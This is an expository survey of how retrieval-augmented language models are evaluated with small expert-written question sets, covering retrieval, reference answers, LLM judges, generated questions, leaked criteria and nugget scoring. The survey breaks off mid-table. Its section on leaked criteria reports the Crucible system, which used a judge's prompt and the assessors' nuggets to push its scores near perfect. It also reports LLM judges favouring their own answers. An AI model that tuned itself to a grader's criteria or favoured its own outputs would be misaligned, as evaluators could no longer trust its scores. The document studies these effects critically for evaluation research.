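# Evaluating the answers of retrieval-augmented language models with small expert-written question sets

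## Retrieval-augmented answers and small expert question sets

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has a language model answer questions from a chosen collection of documents. A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. A search program finds passages in the collection that bear on the question and copies them into the model's prompt, the text the model works from. The model then writes an answer and cites the passages. Professionals already ask AI tools, including RAG systems, many questions. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, estimate that American physicians make tens of millions of clinical requests a month.

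People without training in law, medicine or policy often can't tell a wrong answer in these fields from a right one. Developers and researchers therefore test retrieval-augmented models on questions written by specialists, and specialists either mark the answers or set the standard for marking them. Because specialists are expensive, the tests have only a few dozen or a few hundred questions, and their scores need careful interpretation.

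### From a question to a cited answer

In an invented example, an assistant answers questions from an archive of AI laws. A user asks how soon a company must tell the regulator about a fault in its hiring software that caused it to reject qualified applicants. Section 12 of a statute in the archive gives companies 15 days to report a serious fault, but section 19 shortens this to 3 days if the fault has harmed anyone. The right answer is 3 days because the fault harmed the rejected applicants.

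Developers split the documents into passages before anyone asks a question, because a whole statute is too long and too varied to match against one question. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions from 45 million scientific papers. The system's developers cut each paper into blocks of 250 words and put its title at the head of every block. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) divides a criminal law manual from the Australian state of Victoria along its chapters and subchapters, into 4,876 passages of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Splitting can separate related provisions. In the invented statute, sections 12 and 19 end up in different passages, and nothing in the first refers to the second.

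The next step is indexing, in which an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. This model is usually much smaller than the language model and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The stored vectors are the index.

The embedding model also turns the question into a vector *q*, and the search program ranks every passage vector *p* by its closeness to *q*. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, *q·p* / (|*q*| |*p*|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system keeps the *k* passages with the highest values. If *k* is small, the search may miss the relevant passage, but increasing it adds irrelevant text to the prompt. A larger *k* also means more passages for people to check, which is why Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) stopped at 16 in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented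 Generation for Medicine*. Many systems then rank the passages a second time. OpenScholar takes the 100 closest passages from its index, adds others from web and literature searches, and has a slower model read each one together with the question to rerank them. For questions that span several papers, it gives the language model ten passages.

For the hiring question, section 12 ranks high because it shares the question's vocabulary of faults, companies and regulators. A similarly worded section from another country's law may also rank high. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) reports this error in a real archive of AI laws. Suppose section 19, which is about harm to individuals, falls just below the cutoff.

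The last step is writing. The program puts the *k* passages into the prompt with the question, each under a number, and instructs the model to answer from them and cite the numbers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, liken the change to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book one. Asai and colleagues write the whole process as

*y*, *C* = *G*(*x*, *R*(*x*, *D*)).

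The retriever *R* takes the question *x* and the document collection *D* and returns passages. The generator *G*, the language model, takes the question and those passages and returns the answer *y* with its citations *C*. *G* receives text from *D* only through *R*. The invented assistant therefore answers that the company has 15 days, and cites section 12. In the example, section 12 exists and does give 15 days, but the answer is wrong, and only someone who knows the statute or reads on to section 19 would notice.

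It is hard to say in general how much a system's performance depends on the retriever. Butler and Butler tested three embedding models with two language models on 100 questions and concluded that retrieval matters most. With the best embedding model, the systems answered 94% of the questions correctly on average, against 76.5% and 74% with the other two. Changing the language model moved the average by only 1.6 points. But the best embedding model comes from Butler and Butler's own company, Isaacus, and the other two differ by 2.5 points, hardly more than the language models do.

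### Questions, reference answers and markers

A question set is a fixed list of questions used to test a system. It has to be fixed so that different systems can be compared on the same questions. Usually an expert has also written a reference answer for each question, either in prose or as a list of points that a good answer should contain. For 100 computer science questions, Asai and colleagues had annotators search the literature and list these points, 4.4 per question on average, sorted into those an answer must have and those that are nice to have. A reference answer to the hiring question would need to include the 3 days and section 19, and perhaps the general rule of 15 days.

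An expert annotator is a person with specialist training who writes such material or marks a system's answers, but studies differ in whom they count as experts. Feng and colleagues recruited 149 practising physicians and matched them to questions from their own specialties. Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) hired law students and a paralegal for *CanLegalRAGBench*, a test on Canadian case law. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use "expert" to mean someone with a "strong STEM background" who is good at designing tasks, but who need not specialise in the topic of the question.

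An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades answers in place of a person. Butler and Butler used GPT-5.2 as the judge. For each question, it compared the system's answer with the reference answer and returned 1 if the reference answer followed from the system's answer, and 0 if not. Their internal review put the judge's accuracy at 99%. GPT-5.2 was also one of the two language models being tested, so it graded its own answers as well as the other model's.

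Such judges are attractive because they are cheap. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of long research reports, a judge marked 2,304 reports at an average of 27 cents each, while ten PhD-level annotators marked 12. It is less certain that a judge can stand in for experts than Butler and Butler's 99% suggests. Feng and colleagues gave three language models the same pairs of answers that their physicians had compared. The models mostly picked the same winner as the physicians but ordered the other systems differently. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, their average agreement with the physicians ranged from 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to −0.2 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. These judges had no reference answer to work from, whereas Butler and Butler's did, which probably explains a good part of the gap.

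### Why the sets are small

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, say that specialist test sets have tens to hundreds of items per task because they are expensive to build. One of their examples is CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed. It cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract.

Recent question-answering sets are of the same order of magnitude in size. In law, Butler and Butler's set has 100 questions and Magesh and colleagues' has 202. In medicine, two clinicians marked answers to 100 questions for *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026), a study of answers drawn from clinical guidelines. Kim and colleagues used 200 questions, and Feng and colleagues used 620. In AI policy, Mathur and colleagues' set has 300.

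Writing the questions is part of the expense, though drafting alone can be cheap. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal advice to laypeople in China, 16 undergraduates drafted 800 requests for advice at about six minutes each, for $560. Two legal experts then spent 15 hours apiece deciding whether each request contained enough information, which at $15 an hour cost $450, almost as much as the drafting. Zhao and colleagues could not get real legal queries because of privacy, so a language model wrote the questions, a second model discarded about a fifth of them, and people worked on the answers. By contrast, for *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 39 legal experts built questions and reference answers from court judgments and law firms' files, and a second expert reviewed each case blind.

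Reference answers take longer to write because the writer has to find sources as well as know the subject. Asai and colleagues paid researchers to write 108 questions and answer them with citations from the literature. They collected another 2,759 questions in biomedicine and neuroscience but left these without answers because of the cost.

A reference answer can be reused until the law or the science changes, but every new version of a system produces new answers, and somebody has to check them and their citations. In *ExpertQA* (2023), for which 484 people with training and work experience in their fields took part, marking one answer took 13.83 minutes on average, or about $3.50 at the rate paid. The two clinicians who marked answers to 100 questions about diabetes care produced 600 sets of ratings, because each rated the answers from all three systems. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026)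 write in *DeepFact* that verifying a single claim in a long AI-written research report can take hours, and that one report may contain hundreds of claims. To limit this work, Zhao and colleagues had experts judge the retrieved documents for only 30 of their 532 questions.

Published hours differ greatly, mostly because they cover different work. Three of the sets in the table do not test RAG in particular: Shi and colleagues' set, Sharma and colleagues' set, and *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), for which 17 experts screened and revised exam problems.

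| Set | Field | Questions | Published time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | law | 532 | 15 to 23 minutes per reference answer, at 20 Canadian dollars an hour |
| Shi and colleagues | law | 850 | about 3 hours and over 100 yuan per question |
| Feng and colleagues | medicine | 620 | about 2 minutes per comparison of two answers |
| Asai and colleagues | science | 108 | 56 minutes per question with its answer |
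| *Classroom Final Exam* | science | 449 | about 2 hours per question kept |
| Sharma and colleagues | mixed | 101 | about 28 hours per question with its marking criteria |

In the two minutes in medicine, physicians chose which of two answers they preferred, and most of them saw no citations. Three people in turn used the 28 hours to write, review and adjust about 26 separate marking criteria for each question.

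### Forty out of fifty

Suppose experts have written 50 questions for the invented archive of AI laws, each with a reference answer, and two versions of the assistant have answered them all. System A answers 40 correctly (80%) and system B 35 (70%). If these experts worked as fast as those of Asai and colleagues, writing even this small set of questions and reference answers took about 47 hours, more than a week's work for one specialist. Marking the 100 answers at the pace of *ExpertQA* took another 23 hours, and having a second expert mark every answer would take 23 more.

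Anyone choosing between A and B based on these figures needs to know what the experts marked, how reliably they marked it, and how well the result generalizes beyond these 50 questions.

The same batch of answers can earn very different scores for correctness and for support from the retrieved passages. In Butler and Butler's tests, 77% of one system's answers were correct, while 96% were supported by the passages it had retrieved. The invented answer about the hiring software would fail on correctness and pass on support. A score of "40 out of 50" is therefore ambiguous unless it is reported with the measure used.

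Specialists also make mistakes, and they make many when the checking is laborious. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to verify claims in reports on their own research topics. Hidden among these were claims whose status was already known, four in five of which contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. This rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence from AI agents that disagreed with the existing verdicts. Those reports were harder to check than a short answer about a statute, but five wrong marks among the 100 would be enough to erase A's lead over B.

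How far a result generalises depends on which questions are in the set. Feng and colleagues compared a specialised medical tool, OpenEvidence, with three general-purpose models. On questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence itself, the share of accuracy comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 24.7 percentage points. On questions from HealthBench, an existing test set, the margin was 14.1 points, with the same systems and marking procedure.

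Chance also affects the scores. With 50 questions, each question counts for two percentage points, so A's ten-point lead is a difference of five questions. Another 50 questions from the same experts might have doubled that lead or put B ahead.

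## What the questions represent

Readers can generalize from a score of 40 out of 50 only if they know which larger group of questions (the population) the 50 represent. A question set may represent the questions users ask, in the proportions they ask them. It may instead represent the hard cases of a field, where specialists expect systems to fail or where a wrong answer does the most harm. Or it may represent the contents of a collection, with questions spread over all the documents.

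The choice affects the score. Suppose that 30 of the 50 invented questions need only one provision of a law and 20 need two, like the question about the hiring software. System A answers 27 of the 30 and 13 of the 20. If *w* is the share of one-provision questions in a population, A's expected score on it is

0.90*w* + 0.65(1 − *w*).

The question set has *w* = 0.6, which gives A's score of 80%. If nine in ten of the users' questions need only one provision, A would answer 87.5% of them. If only one in ten do, it would answer 67.5%.

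### The same system on different questions

Wix, which makes software for building websites, has a help centre of 6,221 articles. Cohen, Burg and colleagues (2025), in *WixQA*, tested the same systems on three sets of questions about it. One set has 200 questions from real users, with answers by support experts. For another 200, a language model condensed users' conversations with a support chatbot into single questions with short answers, and experts followed the steps in each answer to see whether they worked. GPT-4o wrote the remaining 6,221 questions, one from each article. A judge, also GPT-4o, rated from 0 to 1 how much of the essential content of the reference answer each system's answer contained. These are the ratings for four language models with the better of two search methods:

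| Language model | Real questions | Condensed conversations | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash looks almost as good as GPT-4o on the generated questions and clearly worse on the other two sets. Some of this discrepancy may be due to the reference answers, which also differ between the sets in length and style.

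Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, found a larger gap at a university faculty in Warsaw. They asked students what they had recently needed to know about their studies and got 322 questions from 89 people, many as short as "Timetable?". Google's NotebookLM generated another 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, on average more than twice as long. The search program put the right page among its first five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the configuration, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. Survey answers may be terser than what students would type into a live assistant, as Kucia and Gawlik point out, so the gap could be smaller in use.

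The students also asked about fewer things. The academic calendar alone answered a quarter of the questions that a page could answer. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5%, as much as the best real search program. The percentages above exclude 157 of the 322 questions, which no page could answer because they called for live or personal information or were too vague.

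A team that tests on questions unlike those its users ask can end up building the wrong system. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied an assistant for the Danish national encyclopedia. One of its search methods has a language model write a hypothetical answer and then looks for articles that resemble it, which raises the total time per query from 37 to 96 seconds. Hussain and Nielbo report that such help from a language model appears necessary for over 90% of generated queries, against 27.8% of real ones. These two figures don't seem to be counted the same way, since the 27.8% includes only queries for which the faster search found nothing. The slower method increased the share of queries with sources found by 14.2 percentage points for real queries and 32.9 for generated keyword queries, which is a fairer comparison and still a large enough difference to change whether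 a team adopts the method.

### Writing questions and sorting them into types

Experts take questions from users' logs, exams, published commentary and their own practice. Magesh and colleagues copied 20 of their 202 legal questions from an existing test and 20 from preparation material for the bar exam, and wrote or adapted the other 162 by hand. Questions from logs have to be selected, and the selection changes the population they represent. For one of the sets in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025), an expert at the software company Pega went through real queries to an internal assistant and kept the 94 that were relevant and sensible. An expert in Warsaw with the same brief might have thrown out much of what the students asked.

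Question writers who start from a document tend to include details that a real user wouldn't know. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, found existing test questions that name the document or even the page with the answer. "What deadline does section 19 set?" would be an example for the invented archive. Writers also tend to assume that only their starting page holds the answer. "How soon must a company report a serious fault?" has a different answer in each country's law, and a marker with one statute in mind would reject the others. Shen and colleagues search the collection for every page that answers a draft question, and add a distinguishing detail to the question if there are more than five. They also criticise questions that seem to test reasoning but only join two unrelated lookups. The hiring question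 is a better test of reasoning, because section 19 changes what section 12 means for the case.

Sorting the questions into types shows where a system fails and lets a reader reweight the score for another population, as with *w* above. Magesh and colleagues use 80 general research questions, 70 whose answers depend on the court or the date, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 with a false premise. In a small set, the types can have very few questions each. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) divides 51 questions into six types, three of which have five questions or fewer, so one answer in any of those three moves that type's score by at least 20 points.

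### False premises and missing answers

A set in which every question has an answer rewards a system for always answering. Real users sometimes ask about things the collection doesn't cover, or assume something untrue. One question in Magesh and colleagues assumes that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels. The best response contradicts the premise and cites a case. For false-premise questions only, they also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources. This leniency may partly explain why the tools were most accurate on these questions.

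*AbstentionBench* (2025) lists six kinds of questions on which a model should abstain: those that rest on a false premise, have no known answer, concern events after the model's training, depend on opinion, leave out a key detail of the situation, or have an unclear intent. A retrieval system should also abstain when the answer exists but isn't in its collection. Systems have handled such questions badly. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026), which used the older GPT-4o mini, every configuration declined fewer than half of the unanswerable questions.

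A system can decline every unanswerable question by declining often, so a test of refusal also needs answerable questions. Five of the 51 questions in *Beyond Top-K* have no answer in the document. An agentic system, in which the language model plans its own searches, declined all five, but it also declined eight that the document does answer. A system with simple text search declined only the five unanswerable questions. The system with ordinary embedding search answered four of the five and declined 11 answerable questions.

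### Fixing the questions before the results

Anyone who tests a system on draft questions before choosing the final set can change its score substantially, even if every question is fair. Suppose a system fails 20 of 100 draft questions. A critic who drops half of the 80 questions it answered correctly can report 20 failures in 60, or 33%. A vendor who drops half of the questions it failed can report 10 failures in 90, or 11%.

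Researchers can prevent this by preregistering, which means depositing their questions and plan in a dated public record before they collect any results. Magesh and colleagues registered their questions on 22 March 2024 and ran them on two legal research tools and GPT-4 over the following month. The questions had been fixed for about two months when they tested a third tool, Westlaw's, in late May after getting access to it. They disclose one exception, a question about abortion law that they had run on a tool before registering. They also reworded some questions slightly during testing to get a factual answer, which the registered plan allowed, and marked those questions in their data.

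Registering a question set before testing prevents researchers from picking questions by their results, but they can still pick questions by the results they expect. Magesh and colleagues expected AI systems to struggle with law that varies by court and changes over time, and they devoted over a third of their questions to it. They had good reason to include these questions, since lawyers do research them, but nobody has shown that they make up a similar share of the questions lawyers ask.

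### Three hundred questions about AI policy

Mathur and colleagues built a retrieval system for AGORA, an archive of 947 AI policy documents, more than half of them from the US Congress. They based their questions on articles about recent AI policy published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, not on users' questions or the archive itself. They took factual statements from the articles and wrote a question that each statement answers, partly by hand and partly with a language model. Policy experts who had worked on the articles helped.

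The team then tried to improve both the retriever and the generator. A language model wrote questions about the archive, and for 127 of them, people marked each retrieved passage as relevant or irrelevant. Training moved the retriever's representation of each question closer to the relevant passages and away from the irrelevant ones. The generator was Mistral-7B, a small open model. People chose between pairs of answers, and training made the model more likely to write the kind they preferred.

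By several measures retrieval got better. The mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, rose from 0.64 to 0.75 in the best variant. The answers to the 300 questions did not improve:

| System | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|
| Mistral without retrieval | 0.581 |
| Original retriever, original Mistral | 0.605 |
| Trained retriever, original Mistral | 0.580 |
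| Original retriever, trained Mistral | 0.601 |
| Trained retriever, trained Mistral | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.4 alone, without web search | 0.777 |

Mathur and colleagues conclude that better components do not guarantee better answers. That may well be true, but they measured the two things on different questions. Their retrieval figures come from 50 questions that a language model generated in the same way as the retriever's training questions, so the retriever may never have improved on the 300 from the commentary. (A third set, 208 generated questions, served to check whether the retrieved text supported the answers. The trained Mistral scored 0.80 and the original 0.78.)

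The system passes the first 20 passages to the generator, and the share of all relevant passages that appear among those 20 fell with training from 0.59 to about 0.5. This fall is uncertain because the annotators marked only passages that the original retriever had placed in its top 50. A relevant passage that only a trained retriever found did not count toward that retriever's score.

Some of the 300 questions concern documents that AGORA doesn't have. One asks which section of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 provides for AI research institutes. The archive had only earlier years' acts, so the retriever returned those, and the original Mistral sometimes presented their contents as the law for 2026. Another asks how South Korea's public sector is supposed to speed up AI adoption. The retriever found passages from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the generator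 described them as South Korean policy. Mathur and colleagues write that stronger retrieval sometimes made such errors more confident, but they support this with individual cases rather than a count. Errors also occurred when the archive had the documents. A policy researcher who reviewed three answers about Turkey found one that first attributed risk tiers to Turkey's AI strategy and later stated that the strategy doesn't mention any.

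The 300 questions therefore tested the system and the archive together, and the score can't separate their effects. A system that correctly replied that the archive has nothing on South Korea's public sector would presumably have lost the point, because the reference answer came from an article, not the archive. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to rely on the assistant, since users will also ask about recent laws, but questions with no document to retrieve are mostly noise for a developer choosing between two retrievers. An expert can solve this with little extra work by noting beside each question which passages answer it, or that none do, and scoring the two groups separately.

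### Questions written by language models

Generated questions cost almost nothing, and systems usually score higher on them. That would do little harm if they at least put systems in the same order as expert questions do. Van Elburg and colleagues tested this on four collections, two from Wikipedia and two from Pega, each with about 100 human and 100 generated questions. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

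τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

They first varied only the retrieval settings, mainly the number of passages returned. On three measures that compare an answer with the reference answer, the average τ ranged from 0.67 to 0.84. Four configurations make six pairs, so one disagreement gives a τ of 0.67. But returning more passages helped on nearly every collection, which made this order easy to reproduce. When they kept retrieval fixed and compared five language models, agreement was often low and sometimes negative. They suspect that the generated questions were too simple and specific to reveal differences between the models, and that GPT-4o had an advantage because it wrote the questions and was also one of the five models.

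The Wix results fit this. The same search method does best on all three question sets, but the ranking of the language models changes: Claude 3.7 comes second on the real questions and last on the generated ones, while GPT-4o mini rises from third to second. In Warsaw, the generated questions were a poor guide even to retrieval. Adding keyword matching to ordinary embedding search raised the score from 84.9% to 89.6% on the generated questions, but the score on the students' questions was 52.7% with it and 54.5% without. That second difference is only three questions out of 165, so the safe conclusion is only that the advantage disappeared. The search with keyword matching still took 1.7 times as long.

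Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, which studied a search competition with 51 human queries and 31 generated ones. The generated queries raised scores and tended to favour systems built on the model that had written them, but they ranked the systems in moderate to high agreement with the human queries. Many of the competing systems probably differed more from one another than the language models in the Wix test did, and large differences still show up with a biased set of questions.

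Automatic quality scores cannot replace expert review. In *ExpertGenQA* (2025), a model trained to predict human preferences scored generated questions much higher after another model reworded them to sound human. It then rated them above expert-written questions, even though their content had not changed. Generated reference answers can also be wrong. Two experts checked 250 of the Wix pairs and found over 90% correct, so the full set of 6,221 could still contain hundreds of errors.

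Generated questions are therefore good for checking that a search program can reach every part of a collection, and probably for setting the number of passages. Choosing a language model requires questions from people. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before a system goes into service.

### Leaked questions and criteria

A question set measures less once the system has had access to it. This happens most simply through training, because models learn from public text, including published test sets and the articles they are based on. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) observes that language models often know enough to answer without the retrieved evidence. GPT-5.4 may have relied on such knowledge when it scored 0.777 on the AI policy questions. Running the model without documents shows which questions it can answer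 from memory, and correct answers to those questions are not evidence that retrieval works. Developers can also fit a system to the set by testing on it repeatedly.

The marking criteria can leak even if the questions don't. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a system can gain from access to the criteria. They used 19 report requests from a public competition, each to be answered from a collection of ten million Chinese, Russian and Persian documents. For each request, assessors working without a language model had written about 10 to 20 nuggets, pieces of information that a good report should contain. A language model then judged which nuggets a report covered and whether its citations supported its sentences.

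The team built Crucible, a system that drafts its own list of nuggets, looks for sentences that cover them, and assembles those sentences into a report. They designed it with the evaluation method in mind, and it beat a similar system designed for another competition by 16% to 100%, depending on the measure. This comparison is weak evidence because the two systems also differ in other ways. The next two comparisons are stronger evidence because only Crucible's access to inside information changed. When Crucible used the judge's own prompt to discard sentences whose citations failed the check, its score for citation support rose by 18% to 20%. When it received the assessors' nuggets in place of its own, it covered 44% to 59% more of them. With both the prompt and the assessors' nuggets, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures.

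Some of the gain may be real, since discarding badly supported sentences is good practice. Dietz and colleagues compared two reports on one topic and could not agree which had more relevant facts, though one of them trusted the citations more in the report made with inside knowledge. In the 2025 competitions, the automatic judge scored the citation support of their filtered systems between 0.97 and 0.99, while human assessors in a related competition scored their systems between 0.59 and 0.80.

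Grading criteria can leak into a system without anyone cheating. An expert on the invented archive might tell the developers that a good answer gives both the general deadline and the exception, and the developers might add that to the system's prompt. Users would benefit, but the score would no longer be an independent check. Dietz and colleagues recommend blind evaluation, in which developers submit a system and never see the nuggets or the judge's prompts. Shen and colleagues plan to replace their questions every year, which limits leakage but makes scores from different years hard to compare.

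### Reference answers that go out of date

One question in a Wikipedia set used by van Elburg and colleagues is how many state parks Virginia has. The reference answer is 38 "as of 2016", so a system that gives a correct, more recent number might be marked wrong. In law, a single decision can reverse the correct answer. Until 2022, American courts judged restrictions on abortion by whether they placed an "undue burden" on the woman. The Supreme Court then overruled the precedent behind that test, so scoring against a reference answer that still relies on it now rewards wrong replies.

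Cohen and colleagues deal with this by publishing a copy of the help centre with the questions, so that the answers still match the documents. They need the copy because about a third of the articles describe features that Wix doesn't yet offer, and each becomes wrong when Wix adds the feature. But testing a system on the copy shows only whether it can answer from old documents. If the assistant will use documents that keep changing, every reference answer needs a date and a note of the passages it depends on, so that an expert can recheck it when one of those passages changes. If the legislature shortened the 3 days in section 19 of the invented statute to 2, the hiring question and any others that depend on that section would need new answers.

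## What counts as a correct answer

An answer is correct if what it says is true and it answers the question. "Companies have 15 days to report a serious fault" is true of the invented statute, but it is the wrong answer to the question about the hiring software, where the deadline is 3 days.

Markers can easily confuse correctness with completeness, relevance or usefulness. Completeness is the share of the required points that an answer contains. If the expert also requires the reason, "3 days" is correct but incomplete. Content is relevant if it bears on the question, so a paragraph on the regulator's history could be true but irrelevant. Usefulness also depends on the reader, since a complete answer may be too long or dense to help them.

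People do not always prefer the more complete answer. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes systems entered in a competition at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. On 17 topics, reports from the system built on GPT-5.6 Sol contained 89% of the points that assessors had listed, compared with 82% for the system built on the open-weight model GLM-5. Yet when assessors compared whole reports side by side, the GLM-5 system did better on 13 of the 17 topics. Its reports were easier to read, but the preference was no stronger where the difference in readability was larger, so the reason for it is unclear.

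A marker needs a rule to turn any of these qualities into a mark, and the same answer can get different marks under different rules. Suppose the invented assistant, after a change to its search settings, finds section 19 and answers: "The company has 3 days because the fault harmed the rejected applicants. Otherwise it would have had 30 days." The first sentence is right. The second is false, because section 12 gives 15 days, and the model took the 30 from another country's law.

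### Matching words and matching meaning

The simplest rule is exact match, which scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. This suits questions whose answer has only one short form. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 very hard academic questions for automatic marking, some multiple-choice and the rest short-answer, and required each to have an unambiguous solution. A marking program can still reject a correct short answer because it is formatted differently from the key, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats questions where this happens as invalid.

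Word overlap gives partial credit. If *a* is the number of words in the answer, *r* the number in the reference answer and *s* the number they share, the usual score is

F1 = 2*s* / (*a* + *r*).

The word-overlap score, 2*s*/(*a* + *r*), is the harmonic mean of *s*/*a*, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and *s*/*r*, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. With "3 days" as the reference, the wrong answer "15 days" and the right answer "three days" both score 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. The assistant's 19-word answer scores 2 × 2 / (19 + 2) = 0.19, mostly because it gives a reason. Word overlap is a poor measure when one number or one "not" decides whether an answer is right.

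A person or an LLM judge can instead compare the meaning of each answer with that of its reference answer. The score is the number of answers that agree divided by the number of questions, which gives A 40 out of 50. Any wording is acceptable, but the marker still has to decide how much of a long answer must agree.

Wang, Garcia Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Quality of Answers for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried a five-point scale at the payments company Visa. They used 155 questions that employees had asked on an internal channel, with their colleagues' replies as reference answers. An answer gets 1 if it is off-topic or made up, 2 if it honestly admits that it can't answer, 3 if it is relevant but notably inaccurate, 4 if it is acceptable and 5 if it is also comprehensive. The company's experts and GPT-4 chose the same mark for only 29.7% of the answers. When Wang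 and colleagues counted 1 to 3 as a rejection and 4 or 5 as an acceptance, the two agreed on 82.6%. (Both rejected roughly three-quarters of the answers, so they would have agreed fairly often by chance.)

The wording of the rule also affected the scores. An earlier version listed correctness, completeness and honesty as criteria, and GPT-4 then graded partly by its own interpretation of them instead of the reference answer. It gave a general reply a 4, but gave the same reply a 2 once the instructions made the reference answer definitive.

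### Nuggets and the TREC method

Nuggets divide the reference answer into pieces that a marker can look for one at a time. TREC introduced them in 2003 for questions that no single phrase can answer. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe their use in a recent competition. Systems received 105 requests of two or three sentences each and answered in at most 400 words from a large collection of web passages. One request asks how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business. The scoring went as follows:

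1. **Finding relevant passages.** Language models split each request into simpler sub-questions, and people reviewed them. NIST assessors then graded passages from 0 to 4, mainly by how many sub-questions each one covered.
2. **Extracting nuggets.** Several language models listed the nuggets in every passage with a grade of at least 1, and GPT-4.1 merged the lists. Assessors rewrote unclear nuggets and split complicated ones.
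3. **Labelling them.** A nugget is vital if a good answer must contain it, and okay if it is helpful but dispensable. The models proposed the labels and the assessors could change them. That athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial was a vital nugget.
4. **Assigning support.** For each answer, an assessor or GPT-4.1 marked every nugget as having full, partial or no support. "Support" here means that the answer contains the nugget. Whether the cited passages back up the answer is a separate check.
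5. **Computing the score.** The main measure is strict vital recall:

*V* = vital nuggets with full support / all vital nuggets.

An answer gets no credit for a nugget it only partly contains, and "okay" nuggets don't count. If an answer fully contains one of three vital nuggets and partly contains the other two, it scores 1/3. A system's score is its average over all requests. Assessors did the final marking by hand for 22 requests, and the best system scored 0.39.

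In *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), Pradeep, Campos and colleagues report that an assessor in the 2024 competition took about 2.5 hours per question to write nuggets from scratch, and about one hour to edit a model's draft. They therefore tested how far a fully automatic version, in which GPT-4o writes and assigns the nuggets, agrees with the assessors. Kendall's τ between the two rankings of whole systems was 0.89 where the assessors had edited drafts and 0.73 where they had written their own nuggets. The second figure comes from only 20 questions, which explains part of the drop.

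Agreement was much lower on individual questions. Where assessors had edited the nuggets, the average τ within a question was 0.49 for the fully automatic version. It rose to 0.66 when the model used the assessors' nuggets and only assigned support. Automatic nugget scores can therefore rank systems that differ clearly, but they are unreliable for identifying which answers went wrong.

Automatic judgments are also less reliable for ranking good systems. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis in which τ fell from 0.89 over 75 systems to 0.51 over the best 20. In the 2025 results, the system with the highest manual score went from 0.39 to 0.48 when GPT-4.1 assigned the same nuggets, while the runner-up went from 0.37 to 0.50 and overtook it. GPT-4.1 gave all 20 hand-marked systems higher scores than the assessors did, whereas GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors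 in 2024. A strict vital recall of 0.45 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what assigned the nuggets.

Even with perfect assignment, strict vital recall measures completeness, not correctness. False statements don't lower an answer's score, and a longer answer has more chances to include the vital nuggets. Zendel and colleagues found that longer answers tended to cover more, with an average within-topic correlation between length and coverage of 0.42 for points written by people and 0.72 for automatically generated nuggets. The choice of vital nuggets can also lower the maximum average score. In the 2026 competition, two of 25 hand-written lists had no vital nuggets, so even perfect answers could average only 0.92.

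### Weighted rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a number of points. Unlike a nugget, a criterion can be something the answer should not do, with negative points. If *w* is a criterion's points and *m* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

*S* = sum of all *w* × *m* / sum of the positive *w*.

A scoring rule can measure correctness and completeness together, and experts can give more weight to what matters more. Many scoring programs raise negative scores to 0.

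The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations published in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for each one, worth between −10 and +10 points. Its successors vary the format:

| Set | Cases | Criteria per case | Particular feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | about 11 | conversations on many health topics |
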